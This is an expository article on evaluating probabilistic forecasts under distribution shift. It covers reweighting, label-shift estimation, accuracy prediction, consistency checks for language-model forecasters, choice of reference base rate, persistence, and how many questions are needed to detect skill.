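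Correcting for covariate shift also requires looking at the cases themselves. The usual method weights each old labelled case by the ratio of how common such cases are now to how common they were before, then recalibrates on the weighted cases. In the example, B's 0.6 group mixed questions with 80% and 40% chances. The 80% type disappears after the shift, so it gets a weight of zero, and the weighted frequency in the group becomes 40%, which is the right forecast. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this method works only if the chance of the event for a given case hasn't changed and the old data include every kind of case that now occurs.

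Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, recalibrate a model without estimating the weights. They corrupt labelled images to several different degrees and fit a temperature for each degree. They then compare the model's average confidence on a new, unlabelled batch with its average on each corrupted set, and use the temperature from the closest match. This assumes that a model equally confident on two sets of images is about equally accurate on both. A base-rate forecaster has the same confidence on every batch, so the method could not detect a shift from its forecasts.

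## Whether the difference shows before outcomes are known

Every way of judging forecasts before the outcomes are known depends on an assumption about the new cases, as Salvador and colleagues' recalibration method does. Without one, the cases and forecasts can look exactly the same whether or not the forecasts are informative.

### Two worlds with the same forecasts

Suppose forecaster B meets 100 new questions and again says 0.6 on 40 of them and 0.1 on the other 60. In one world the old pattern still holds, so 60% of the first group and 10% of the second resolve yes. B's Brier score is 0.15, which beats the base rate's 0.21 by 0.06. In the other world, a concept shift has broken the link between what B looks at and what happens, and 30% of the questions in each group resolve yes. B's resolution is then zero and its reliability term is

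0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.06.

B's Brier score is 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.27, so B loses 0.06 to the base rate.

Before the outcomes are known, the two worlds can't be told apart because the questions and forecasts are the same in both. The gain in one world equals the loss in the other, since both equal the variance of B's forecasts, or their sharpness. This variance is all resolution if the forecasts are calibrated, and all miscalibration if the groups don't differ and the average forecast matches the base rate.

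Knowing the new base rate wouldn't help, since it is 0.3 in both worlds. With that base rate, B's Brier score could be anywhere from 0.09 (if 75% of the first group and none of the second resolve yes) to 0.39 (if none of the first group and half of the second resolve yes).

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how a concept shift can make a good model overconfident. In the old data, one feature completely determines the label, and a second feature is irrelevant. After the shift, the second feature determines how random the labels are. The model was optimal on the old data and had no reason to use the second feature, so its forecasts stay as confident as before.

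A constant forecast is the exception, because its resolution is certain to be zero before any outcomes are known. Forecasts that barely vary are almost as easy to judge, because a forecaster's gain over the base rate can't exceed twice the product of the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes. With a base rate of 0.3, the outcomes have a standard deviation of about 0.46, so forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.01 can gain at most 2 × 0.01 × 0.46, or about 0.009. But variation in the forecasts doesn't show that a forecaster is informed, since anyone can add noise to a base rate.

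Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general result about accuracy, the share of cases a classifier gets right. They suppose a tester knows everything about the old cases, including their outcomes, and the exact mix of new cases. The tester can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if this knowledge, together with some assumption about the shift, determines the probability of each outcome for every new case. Anyone who knew those probabilities could make the best possible forecasts, so grading a classifier without outcomes is, in general, as hard as building the best one.

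*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a two-worlds argument for prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to include the right one at a specified rate. To reach that rate in one world, the sets must include answers that are spurious in the other.

### What each assumption lets a tester estimate

A tester who makes an assumption about the shift can combine old cases whose outcomes are known (labelled cases) with new cases whose outcomes are not. Suppose B's 0.6 group grows from 40% of the questions to 51.4%, as in the earlier example where label shift raised the base rate to 0.5. In the new cases, the tester sees only the two groups' shares, 51.4% and 48.6%.

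Under covariate shift, only the mix of groups changes, and the frequencies within them are still 60% and 10%. The tester can reweight the old labelled questions to match the new mix. Each old question in the 0.6 group gets a weight of 51.4/40 = 1.29, and each in the 0.1 group gets 48.6/60 = 0.81. B's average squared error on the old questions was 0.24 in the 0.6 group and 0.09 in the 0.1 group, so its estimated Brier score on the new questions is 0.514 × 0.24 + 0.486 × 0.09 = 0.167. B is still calibrated, so the new base rate is its average forecast, 0.36.

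Real cases have many features, and the tester has to estimate the weights. Moreo describes a method that trains a second classifier to tell new cases from old ones. If the two sets are the same size and this classifier gives a case a 75% chance of being new, such cases are three times as common as before, so the weight is 3. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a tester can also weight broad slices of the data that matter for the model's errors, which avoids estimating weights over every feature.

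Under label shift, B still says 0.6 on 80% of events and 22.9% of non-events, but the base rate b is unknown. The share of new questions in the 0.6 group must then be 0.8b + 0.229(1 − b). Solving for b gives

b = (0.514 − 0.229) ÷ (0.8 − 0.229) = 0.5.

The tester next reweights the old questions by outcome, giving each event a weight of 0.5/0.3 and each non-event a weight of 0.5/0.7. The estimated Brier score is 0.19, which matches B's actual score in the earlier example.

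Researchers have long used this formula to estimate base rates, and *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) popularized it in machine learning. It works only if the forecaster separates events from non-events. A gives the same forecast to both, so the denominator is zero and A's forecasts can't be used to estimate the new base rate. If the denominator is small but not zero, the estimate is unstable.

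Another method for label shift alternates between estimating the base rate and updating the forecasts. The tester averages B's forecasts and treats the result, 0.357, as the new base rate. Correcting the odds for this rate changes the forecasts to 0.66 and 0.13, which average 0.40. Repeating these steps brings the estimate to 0.5. The first estimate, 0.357, is correct under covariate shift and the final one, 0.5, is correct under label shift, although both come from the same data. Newer methods, such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), still assume label shift.

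The table adds a third possibility, in which 30% of the questions in each group resolve yes. Accuracy is the share of questions B gets right if we read 0.6 as yes and 0.1 as no.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | 30% in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base rate | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B's accuracy | 75% | 79% | 49% |
| B's Brier score | 0.167 | 0.190 | 0.276 |
| B's skill score against the new base rate | 0.27 | 0.24 | −0.31 |

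Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class. They show that every classifier's error under covariate shift differs from its error under label shift, so no method can be right about both.

### Which assumptions unlabelled cases can refute

A tester can sometimes rule out label shift as the only change before outcomes are known. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) explains that under label shift, the new cases must be a mixture of the same two populations as before, the events and the non-events, in new proportions. B's 0.6 group must therefore make up between 22.9% and 80% of the new questions. In the earlier covariate-shift example it made up only 10%, which would require an impossible base rate of −0.23, so label shift alone can't explain the change. A share of 51.4% is consistent with label shift, but covariate shift could have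 produced it too. Checking other features as well as B's forecasts makes the test stricter.

The covariate shift assumption is much harder to refute, because it allows any new mix of cases. Unlabelled data can reveal kinds of case that were missing from the old data, and their presence makes reweighting unreliable. But without outcomes, we can't tell whether the chance of the event for a given case has changed, which is the part of the assumption on which B's two worlds differed.

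Unlabelled data can also show that some shift has occurred. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* compares a classifier's predictions on old and new cases, which is easier than comparing all their features. If label shift is the only possible kind, the predictions change exactly when the base rate does. The test sometimes detects other kinds of shift too, but no such test can detect a concept shift that leaves the mix of cases unchanged, because the predictions stay the same as well.

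What a detected change means depends on what the tester assumes is fixed. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) shows that under label shift, any departure from the expected data means the base rate has changed. If the mix of cases is fixed instead, a departure means the chances for given cases have changed, but this change can appear only in the outcomes.

### Predicting accuracy from confidence and agreement

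Several methods predict a classifier's accuracy on new cases without requiring the kind of shift to be specified. The simplest uses the model's average confidence in its chosen answers as the prediction, which is usually too high because models tend to be overconfident on shifted data.

Garg and colleagues proposed using a confidence threshold to predict accuracy instead. If a model gets 80% of the old labelled images right, they set the threshold so that 80% of those images exceed it. They then predict that the model's accuracy on a new batch will equal the share of images in that batch above the threshold. If 60% exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 60%.

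A third method trains two models on the same data from different random starts and uses the share of new cases on which they disagree as the predicted error rate. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each method's predicted accuracy and the true accuracy. Garg and colleagues first applied temperature scaling fitted on old data.

| New cases | Average confidence | Agreement of two models | Confidence threshold |
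|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 17 classes of living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| The same 17 classes, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

The threshold had the lowest error in every row, and an error of 2 to 4 points is small enough to be useful. But its error was 14.5 points when the classes contained subtypes the model had never seen, and about 20 points on a similar test with non-living things.

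Garg and colleagues prove that the threshold is exactly right in a simple setting where the classifier relies partly on a misleading clue and the clue's reliability changes. If the cases in each class also cluster closer to the boundary between the classes, the method overestimates accuracy. The method's good results show that confidence and accuracy fall together in many of the shifts researchers have collected, but not that they will in the next one. In B's two worlds, accuracy is 78% and 54%, and any method that uses only the cases and forecasts must predict the same figure for both.

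These methods also work badly for base-rate forecasters. Two copies of A always agree, so the agreement method predicts perfect accuracy, but A's answer of "no" is right 70% of the time. The threshold method fails because either all of A's forecasts exceed a given level or none do. Even a correct prediction of 70% accuracy wouldn't show whether a forecaster can tell cases apart, because always answering "no" is also right 70% of the time.

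### Calibration, base rates and accuracy as one problem

Moreo proves that calibrating a classifier, estimating the base rate, and predicting accuracy are equivalent tasks when outcomes are yes-or-no and the new cases have no labels. A perfect method for any one of them would solve the other two.

Suppose a tester had a perfect base-rate estimator that worked on any set of cases. It would give 30% in both worlds for all 100 of B's questions, but for the 40 questions in the 0.6 group it would give 60% in one world and 30% in the other. The tester could calibrate B by replacing each forecast with the rate in its group, and could add up the correct answers to get B's accuracy. Conversely, a tester with a perfect calibrator could average the calibrated forecasts to get the base rate, and could get accuracy by calibrating the predicted yeses and the predicted noes separately. The calibrator may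 even give every case in each set the same number, because only the two averages matter.

The proofs assume perfect methods, so Moreo also tested real ones and adapted each to the other two tasks. To imitate covariate shift, Moreo trained language models to classify reviews from one website (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes or Yelp) as positive or negative, then tested them on mixtures of reviews from that site and another. To imitate label shift, Moreo drew test samples with random base rates from ten tabular datasets.

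| Task | Best under covariate shift | Best under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Methods adapted from accuracy prediction and base-rate estimation | Alternating between forecasts and base rate |
| Base-rate estimation | A calibration method based on reweighting | Matching the new forecasts to a mixture of the old classes |
| Accuracy prediction | Change in average confidence, Garg and colleagues' threshold | Equations that assume label shift, change in average confidence |

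The ranking of methods for estimating base rates under covariate shift was almost the reverse of the ranking under label shift. The reweighting method that came first under covariate shift came last under label shift, behind counting the predicted yeses. Moreo concludes that a user should be "pretty sure" about the type of shift before choosing a method.

The change-in-confidence method was the most versatile, doing reasonably well on all three tasks under both shifts. It uses samples of old labelled data to learn how accuracy varies with average confidence. Moreo points out that the method may have had an advantage, because its training samples differed according to the kind of shift.

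Under covariate shift, this method's average error in predicting accuracy ranged from 1.6 to 6.6 points across the combinations of model and websites. Assuming that accuracy hadn't changed gave errors of 1.7 to 11.3 points. No method fully compensated for the strongest covariate shifts. Moreo did not test concept shift, where the two-worlds argument applies fully.

### Logical consistency as a substitute for outcomes

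We can also check forecasts of world events against each other before the outcomes are known, because some questions are logically related. Someone who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 70% chance of not winning has made at least one mistake.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten consistency checks to test forecasters built on eight language models. The negation check requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add to 1. The conditional check requires the probability of P, times the probability of Q given P, to equal the probability of both P and Q. The researchers measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and compared the results with Brier scores on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 questions generated from news articles.

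More consistent forecasters usually had better Brier scores. For the conditional check, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation it was 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that violated the check more tended to score better. Stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the relationship. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%.

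A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question provides no information but passes the negation check. Paleka and colleagues point out that this forecaster also passes two other checks, and working through their list of ten shows that it passes seven in total. The three it fails are the conditional check (0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5), a longer version of that check, and one that splits "P or Q" into two separate cases. On the news questions, these three checks had the highest correlations with the Brier score, from 0.63 to 0.75.

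But an ignorant forecaster can pass those checks too, by treating P and Q as independent coin tosses and giving each 0.5, both 0.25 and at least one 0.75. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is hard without a consistent model of the world. Such a model can still be wrong, though, and the laws of probability give no reason to prefer one consistent set of forecasts to another.

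Making forecasts more consistent is a poor way to make them more informative. Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to remove violations of particular consistency checks. The forecasts improved on those checks, but not reliably on other checks or in Brier score.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues found much the same in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) with GPT-5.1, a newer model that could search the news. They tested it on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark, and generated related questions for each.

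| Change to the forecasts | Change in Brier score | Violations of ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest adjustment that makes them consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 reconciles them itself | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| The same, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
| The same, with the reasoning but not trained for consistency | −9.7% | −37% |

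Forecasts violate ordering when they give a narrower event a higher probability than the broader event that includes it, such as 40% for a win by at least 1% of the vote and 50% for a win by at least 5%. The smallest adjustment that makes them consistent changes both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the adjustment makes it wrong.

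Judging by the last three rows, the gains came mostly from the evidence in the reasoning. The trained model was much less accurate without the reasoning, though nearly as consistent. Without the consistency training, the model was about as accurate but far less consistent. The trained model also learned from the outcomes of earlier questions, so it isn't an example of improvement through logic alone.

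Inconsistency can prove that a forecaster isn't a true expert, but the forecaster may still be informed, because contradictory forecasts can separate likely events from unlikely ones.

### What a few outcomes add

A small labelled sample of new cases provides the information that all these methods have to assume. If a tester learns the outcomes of ten questions from each of B's groups, we should expect about six yeses in one group and one in the other in the first world, and about three in each group in the second. Chance can obscure this difference in such small samples, but the outcomes still help distinguish the two worlds.

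A tester can estimate each group's share of the questions from thousands of unlabelled cases and use the few labels to estimate how often each group resolves yes. The labels can also test the assumption of covariate shift directly. If the 0.6 group used to resolve yes 60% of the time and now does so 30% of the time, either the chances have changed or the group contains a different mix of questions, and reweighting by group would give the wrong answer.

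Labels may also show where a model has become unreliable. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* argues that using a separate model to audit the old one can give better warnings than retraining under some shifts, such as when a previously irrelevant feature starts to matter.

The sample has to represent the new cases, and the first outcomes to arrive often don't. Early defaults may have distorted the LendingClub records this way. The problem is worse for long-range forecasts. Paleka and colleagues assembled 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, because the outcomes were years away. A tester who wants evidence sooner can score the same forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but then has to assume that short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts.

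## Which base rate to compare with, and how many outcomes are needed

Even when outcomes are known, whether a forecaster counts as informative depends on the reference forecast, because the same forecasts can score better than one base rate and worse than another. A small real advantage may also take hundreds of questions to detect.

### Categories with different base rates

Suppose a set of questions has two equal-sized categories, and 80% of questions resolve yes in one and 20% in the other. A forecaster who gives every question its category's rate, 0.8 or 0.2, can't tell apart questions in the same category. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both categories. Always forecasting the pooled base rate of 0.5 scores 0.25, so the forecaster's skill score against it is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. Against each category's own base rate, the skill score is zero. AUC has the same problem.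 It is 0.80 over all the questions, slightly above forecaster B's 0.79, but 0.5 within each category.

*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) demonstrates the effect with two imaginary islands with unpredictable weather. Each day's temperature is a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at α on one island and −α on the other. The forecasts are random draws from the same curves, unrelated to the day's weather. The event is a temperature above zero, so an α of 0.84 gives base rates of 80% and 20%. If α is zero, the forecasts have no skill. As α grows, the forecasts still contain no information about any particular day, but the skill score for the two islands together keeps rising.

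This apparent skill comes entirely from differences between the category rates. If each of a forecaster's groups contains cases from only one category, the resolution in Murphy's formula is the variance of the category rates around the pooled rate plus the variance of the group frequencies around their own category's rate. In the example, the first variance is 0.09 and the second is 0.

Suppose a better forecaster splits the 80% category into halves that resolve yes 90% and 70% of the time, and the 20% category into halves at 30% and 10%. This adds 0.01 to resolution and lowers the Brier score to 0.15. The skill score against the pooled rate rises only from 0.36 to 0.40, although only the better forecaster can separate questions within a category. Against the category rates, the better forecaster scores 0.06 and the other scores 0. Hamill and Juras warn that varying base rates can hide the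 difference between good and mediocre forecasts in this way.

They also found a large effect in real rain forecasts for the United States, covering January and February over 25 years. They measured it with the equitable threat score, which rates yes-or-no forecasts after allowing for hits by chance. For rain above 5 mm in a day, the score was 0.415 when they pooled the whole country. It fell to about 0.28 when they grouped places into six categories by how often such rain falls, scored each category separately and averaged the results.

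Hamill and Juras recommend this separate scoring where there are enough data. Another solution is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example as a temperature above each island's own median. Hamill and Juras also advise testers to run base-rate forecasts through the scoring procedure first and check that the result is zero.

### Whether knowing the category's rate is information

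Under the definition of resolution, a forecaster who knows the category rates is informative. Someone who knows only the pooled rate would benefit from the forecasts. At a ticket price of 0.5, someone who follows them earns 0.3 per question on average, while someone who relies on the pooled rate earns nothing. Categories also can't be sharply distinguished from other patterns. B's two groups of questions are categories too, so a tester who gave no credit for recognising categories would have to give B none.

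The islanders would see it differently. They already know their own climate, so a forecaster who repeats its long-run frequencies tells them nothing.

Both views make sense because they concern users who start with different knowledge. A reasonable rule is that the reference forecast should use every distinction the user could make without the forecaster. The tester should fix these categories before seeing the outcomes. Categories chosen afterwards could be so narrow that each holds a single outcome, which would make the reference forecast perfect. It also helps to report more than one comparison. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026), which predicted which brands chatbots would mention, required its main forecaster to beat a constant, the overall rate and each brand's own history on both the Brier and logarithmic scores.

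A forecaster who gives each category's rate, like B in the earlier example of covariate shift, stays calibrated when only the mix of categories changes. Passing a calibration test after such a shift therefore doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything beyond those rates.

### Old, recent and hindsight rates

The reference rate can also come from different periods. If the base rate moves from b₀ to b₁, a forecaster who keeps saying b₀ has a Brier score of

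(b₁ − b₀)² + b₁(1 − b₁).

Forecasting the old rate b₀ instead of the new rate b₁ therefore adds (b₁ − b₀)² to the score. If the rate moves from 0.3 to 0.4, this raises the score by 0.01, from 0.24 to 0.25. A forecaster who notices the change will beat the old rate by that amount, even if they give every case the same probability.

The table compares four references after such a shift. Half the questions are in a category whose rate has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, and the other half are in one whose rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.2. The forecaster being tested has a Brier score of 0.22.

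| Reference forecast | Reference's Brier score | Forecaster's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Training-period rate (0.3) | 0.250 | 0.12 |
| Average of the last 50 outcomes | 0.245 | 0.10 |
| Test-period rate, known only afterwards (0.4) | 0.240 | 0.08 |
| Training-period category rates (0.5 and 0.1) | 0.210 | −0.05 |

The forecaster beats all three pooled rates but loses to someone who looked up the old rate for each category.

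The training-period rate is the easiest to obtain and often the easiest to beat. It suits a tester asking whether a model is better than continuing to use the old rate, but it gives credit for following a trend. Barnston et al. (2010) report that seasonal forecasts had more skill for temperature than for rain or snow, partly because they correctly gave higher chances of above-normal temperatures as the climate warmed. Suppose "above normal" originally meant the warmest third of years and now happens in half of them. Always forecasting 50% then beats the old rate by (1/2 − 1/3)² = 0.028, even though it doesn't distinguish one year from another.

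A moving rate, the average of the last n outcomes, removes much of this advantage, but it is noisy. When the base rate is 0.4, the moving rate has a variance of 0.24/n, which adds to its Brier score. With 50 outcomes, the penalty is 0.005 if all of them came after the change. With fewer than 24, the penalty exceeds 0.01 and the moving rate does worse than the outdated one. A shorter window adapts faster, but the base rate must change more before it beats the outdated rate.

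Comparing with the test-period rate gives forecasters no credit for knowing the overall level, so it is the best of the three pooled rates for testing whether a forecaster separates cases. But nobody could have used this rate in advance, and it fits the sample slightly too well. On N independent questions, its expected advantage over the true rate b is b(1 − b)/N. At a base rate of 0.3, that is 0.002 for 100 questions but 0.01 for 20. Hamill and Juras note that this can make forecasters look less skilful than they are.

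MacKay (2025) notes in *Who has the best probabilities?* that dividing by the score of a hindsight rate also gives forecasters a slight incentive to misstate their beliefs. That score is lowest when an uncommon event turns out even rarer than expected, so errors count for more in those samples, and a forecaster can gain by moving the forecasts slightly towards zero. Subtracting one Brier score from the other avoids this problem.

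Some testers use a much harder reference than the base rate, such as a market price. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) scores AI forecasters by how far their Brier score improves on that of the price on the prediction market Polymarket. A forecaster who copies the price scores zero, even though the price may separate likely events from unlikely ones very well. A zero on this measure therefore means that the forecaster adds nothing to the price, whereas a zero against the base rate can mean that the forecaster has no information at all.

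No reference gives all unskilled forecasters the same skill score, because different unskilled forecasts get different values under any proper score, as Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in a set of slides. At a base rate of 0.3, always saying 0.3 gets a Brier score of 0.21, always saying 0.5 gets 0.25, and saying 1 on a random 30% of questions and 0 on the rest gets 0.42. Jolliffe and Stephenson also describe a dispute over whether the reference should be lenient enough to give most unskilled forecasts a skill score of at least zero. With the base rate as the reference, constant and random forecasts have an expected skill score of at most zero, but some forecasters with real information, such as C, also fall below zero.

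### When "no change" is the forecast to beat

For a series such as monthly temperatures, the reference forecast can repeat the last value, a method meteorologists call persistence. Van den Dool and Nap (1981), in *An explanation of persistence in monthly mean temperatures in the Netherlands*, call it a "lazy man's forecast" and say that laborious methods had rarely improved much on such simple rules.

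The accuracy of repeating the last value depends on the correlation r between one value and the next. If the series has a stable average and variance v, forecasting the average has a mean squared error of v, and repeating the last value has one of 2(1 − r)v. The best mixture of the two forecasts the average plus r times the last value's difference from it, with an error of (1 − r²)v. The table sets v to 1.

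| Correlation | Long-run average | Last value | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Persistence beats the long-run average only when the correlation between successive values is above 0.5, and it is hardest to beat when the quantity changes little between forecasts. At De Bilt, an inland Dutch weather station, the correlation between neighbouring months reached about 0.4 at the end of winter and summer and was negligible between April and May. On a lightship in the North Sea it was as high as 0.6, because the water keeps its warmth or cold for months. After a lasting jump in the level of a series, persistence catches up in one step, while the old average stays wrong.

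The same arithmetic applies to yes-or-no events. In the earlier climate where rain follows 65% of wet days and 15% of dry ones, it rains on 30% of days and r is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. Forecasting 1 after a wet day and 0 after a dry one is wrong on 21% of days, so its Brier score is 0.21, the same as the base rate's. Forecasting 0.65 after a wet day and 0.15 after a dry one scores 0.1575. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.15 would have a skill score of 0.29 against the base rate but only 0.05 against the 0.65 and 0.15 forecasts.

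Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, argues for using the best mixture of the two because it is more accurate than either alone, and expects this to lower many published skill scores. Murphy says meteorologists had known about the mixture's advantage for about 30 years, but that it had changed their practice little. Landsea and Knaff (2000) took this approach with forecasts of the 1997–98 El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific. They replaced persistence with a statistical model that also used the typical course of past events and the trend over recent months.

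When people need a yes-or-no forecast, the best simple rule also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Briggs and Ruppert, in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, define skill as improvement on that rule. If missed rain and false alarms are equally bad, someone who knows only the 30% base rate should always predict a dry day, but someone who also knows yesterday's weather should predict rain after every wet day.

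### How many independent questions are needed

Once the reference is fixed, the tester has to separate skill from luck. The most efficient way is to compare the two forecasts question by question. Let the reference be b and the forecast be b + e. The forecaster's margin on one question is

(b − y)² − (b + e − y)² = 2e(y − b) − e².

MacKay likens e² to a stake that the forecaster pays for departing from the base rate, and the rest to the payoff, which is positive if the departure was in the right direction.

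Forecaster B says 0.6 on 40% of questions and 0.1 on the rest. A new forecaster, D, says 0.4 on half of the questions and 0.2 on the other half. Both are calibrated, and the base rate is 0.3.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Share of questions | Margin over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.6 | Yes | 24% | +0.33 |
| B | 0.6 | No | 16% | −0.27 |
| B | 0.1 | Yes | 6% | −0.32 |
| B | 0.1 | No | 54% | +0.08 |
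| D | 0.4 | Yes | 20% | +0.13 |
| D | 0.4 | No | 30% | −0.07 |
| D | 0.2 | Yes | 10% | −0.15 |
| D | 0.2 | No | 40% | +0.05 |

B's average margin, or edge, is 0.06. Its average squared margin is 0.0474, so the variance of its margin is 0.0474 − 0.06² = 0.0438. D's edge is 0.01, and the variance of its margin is 0.0081 − 0.01² = 0.0080.

The standard error of an average over N independent questions is the square root of variance/N. Setting the edge equal to two standard errors gives

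N = 4 × variance ÷ edge².

For B this is 4 × 0.0438 ÷ 0.0036, or about 49 questions. For D it is 4 × 0.0080 ÷ 0.0001 = 320.

At these sample sizes, the observed margin has about an even chance of exceeding two standard errors, because it is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many questions, roughly 100 for B and 650 for D. After 100 questions, D's standard error is 0.009, almost as large as its expected margin, and D has about a 13% chance of scoring worse than the base rate.

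D isn't necessarily a poor forecaster. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains that the score of someone who knows every true probability depends on how those probabilities are distributed. If the true chance is 40% for half of the questions and 20% for the other half, D's forecasts are perfect and nobody can expect a larger edge. If the true chances were 35% and 25%, the best possible edge would be 0.0025, and demonstrating it would take about 1,330 questions.

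Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an edge of 0.02 over the market price takes about 350 questions to detect with 80% probability, and that an edge of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. The factor of four assumes that the margins vary equally in both cases. When the comparison is with a base rate, a calibrated forecaster with a smaller edge usually stays closer to it, so the margins vary less. By the two-standard-error rule, a forecaster like D needs about 150 questions with an edge of 0.02 and roughly twice as many with an edge of 0.01.

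The comparison takes far more data if the tester calculates a separate margin of error for each Brier score. The squared errors have variances of 0.0336 for the base rate and 0.0352 for D. Treating the errors as unrelated gives 4 × (0.0336 + 0.0352) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,750 questions instead of 320. Subtracting one score from the other on each question removes most of this variation, because a surprising yes raises the squared error of both D and the base rate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, makes the same argument for paired comparisons, which can detect a forecaster who is always 1% closer to the outcome. Detecting this with separate intervals would be difficult.

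Forecasting tournaments often fix the number of questions regardless of such calculations. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions to test whether language models forecast better after seeing each other's reasoning. The smallest effect it had an 80% chance of detecting ranged from 0.023 to 0.061 on the logarithmic score, depending on how much the paired differences varied. The observed effects were all between 0.008 and 0.022 in size, so the three that were not statistically significant provide little evidence about whether deliberation helps or hurts.

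### Questions that depend on one event

These sample sizes assume that each question supplies a separate piece of evidence. Questions about the states in an American presidential election don't, because a polling error in one state tends to appear in others. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy after T elections with N states each:

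σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

Here σ² is the variance for one state, and ρ is the correlation between the forecaster's successes in any two states in the same election. More states reduce the first term but not the second. Rearranging the formula shows that N correlated results are equivalent to N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 states are equivalent to 8.5 independent results, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 10. With a correlation of 0.5, 50 states are equivalent to about two. If D's margins had a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 50 questions, D would need about 1,900 questions instead of 320, drawn from 38 separate groups.

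Grimmer and colleagues simulated future elections from the 2020 model of FiveThirtyEight, a polling-analysis website, and compared its state-level Brier scores with those of four rivals. Although the model was correct by construction, it took 14 to 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years, to distinguish it reliably from the rivals.

Another of their figures, 2,588 years, comes from a simpler simulation in which the favourite has an 89% chance of winning every election. One forecaster always says 89% and the other always says 85%. Both are base-rate forecasters in the sense used here, so the simulation measures how long it takes to detect a slightly wrong rate, for which the penalty is only (0.89 − 0.85)² = 0.0016 per election. Distinguishing the correct forecaster from one who always says 50% takes 28 years.

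Berry (2024), in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, replies that several statistical methods can evaluate election forecasts in a reasonable time, and that forecasts which have survived many elections are probably informative. The 28-year figure supports the first claim when the forecasts are compared with a weak reference. Survival is weaker evidence that a forecast is informative, because people may keep a forecaster for being calibrated, as Dawid suggested for medical systems. A forecaster who always gives the base rate can also be calibrated.

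Shared events also reward bold guessing. Paleka, Goel and colleagues show this with a hidden coin toss, which could stand for an election. One result gives every question a two-thirds chance of resolving yes, and the other gives every question a one-third chance. A forecaster who doesn't know the result should say 50% each time, for a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who bets on the first result says 67% each time and scores 0.22 if right and 0.33 if wrong. The average, 0.28, is worse than 0.25, but the bold forecaster still finishes ahead half of the time. If another contestant bets on the second result, one of the two will almost certainly beat the forecaster who says 50% once there are enough questions.

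The lucky guesser's margin of 0.028 comes from one correct guess about a coin toss. With 1,000 questions, a tester who treats them as independent will find that the margin is more than five standard errors and could mistake it for overwhelming evidence of skill. Adding more questions that depend on the same event makes the false result look even more certain.

Prizes for first place encourage such bets. MacKay describes football prediction contests at a university mathematics department, where people just behind the leader near the end would do best to state more extreme probabilities than they believe. The leader has the opposite incentive, and MacKay once protected a lead by switching to cautious forecasts for the last few games. MacKay then noticed that these forecasts almost matched the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up had been submitting throughout.

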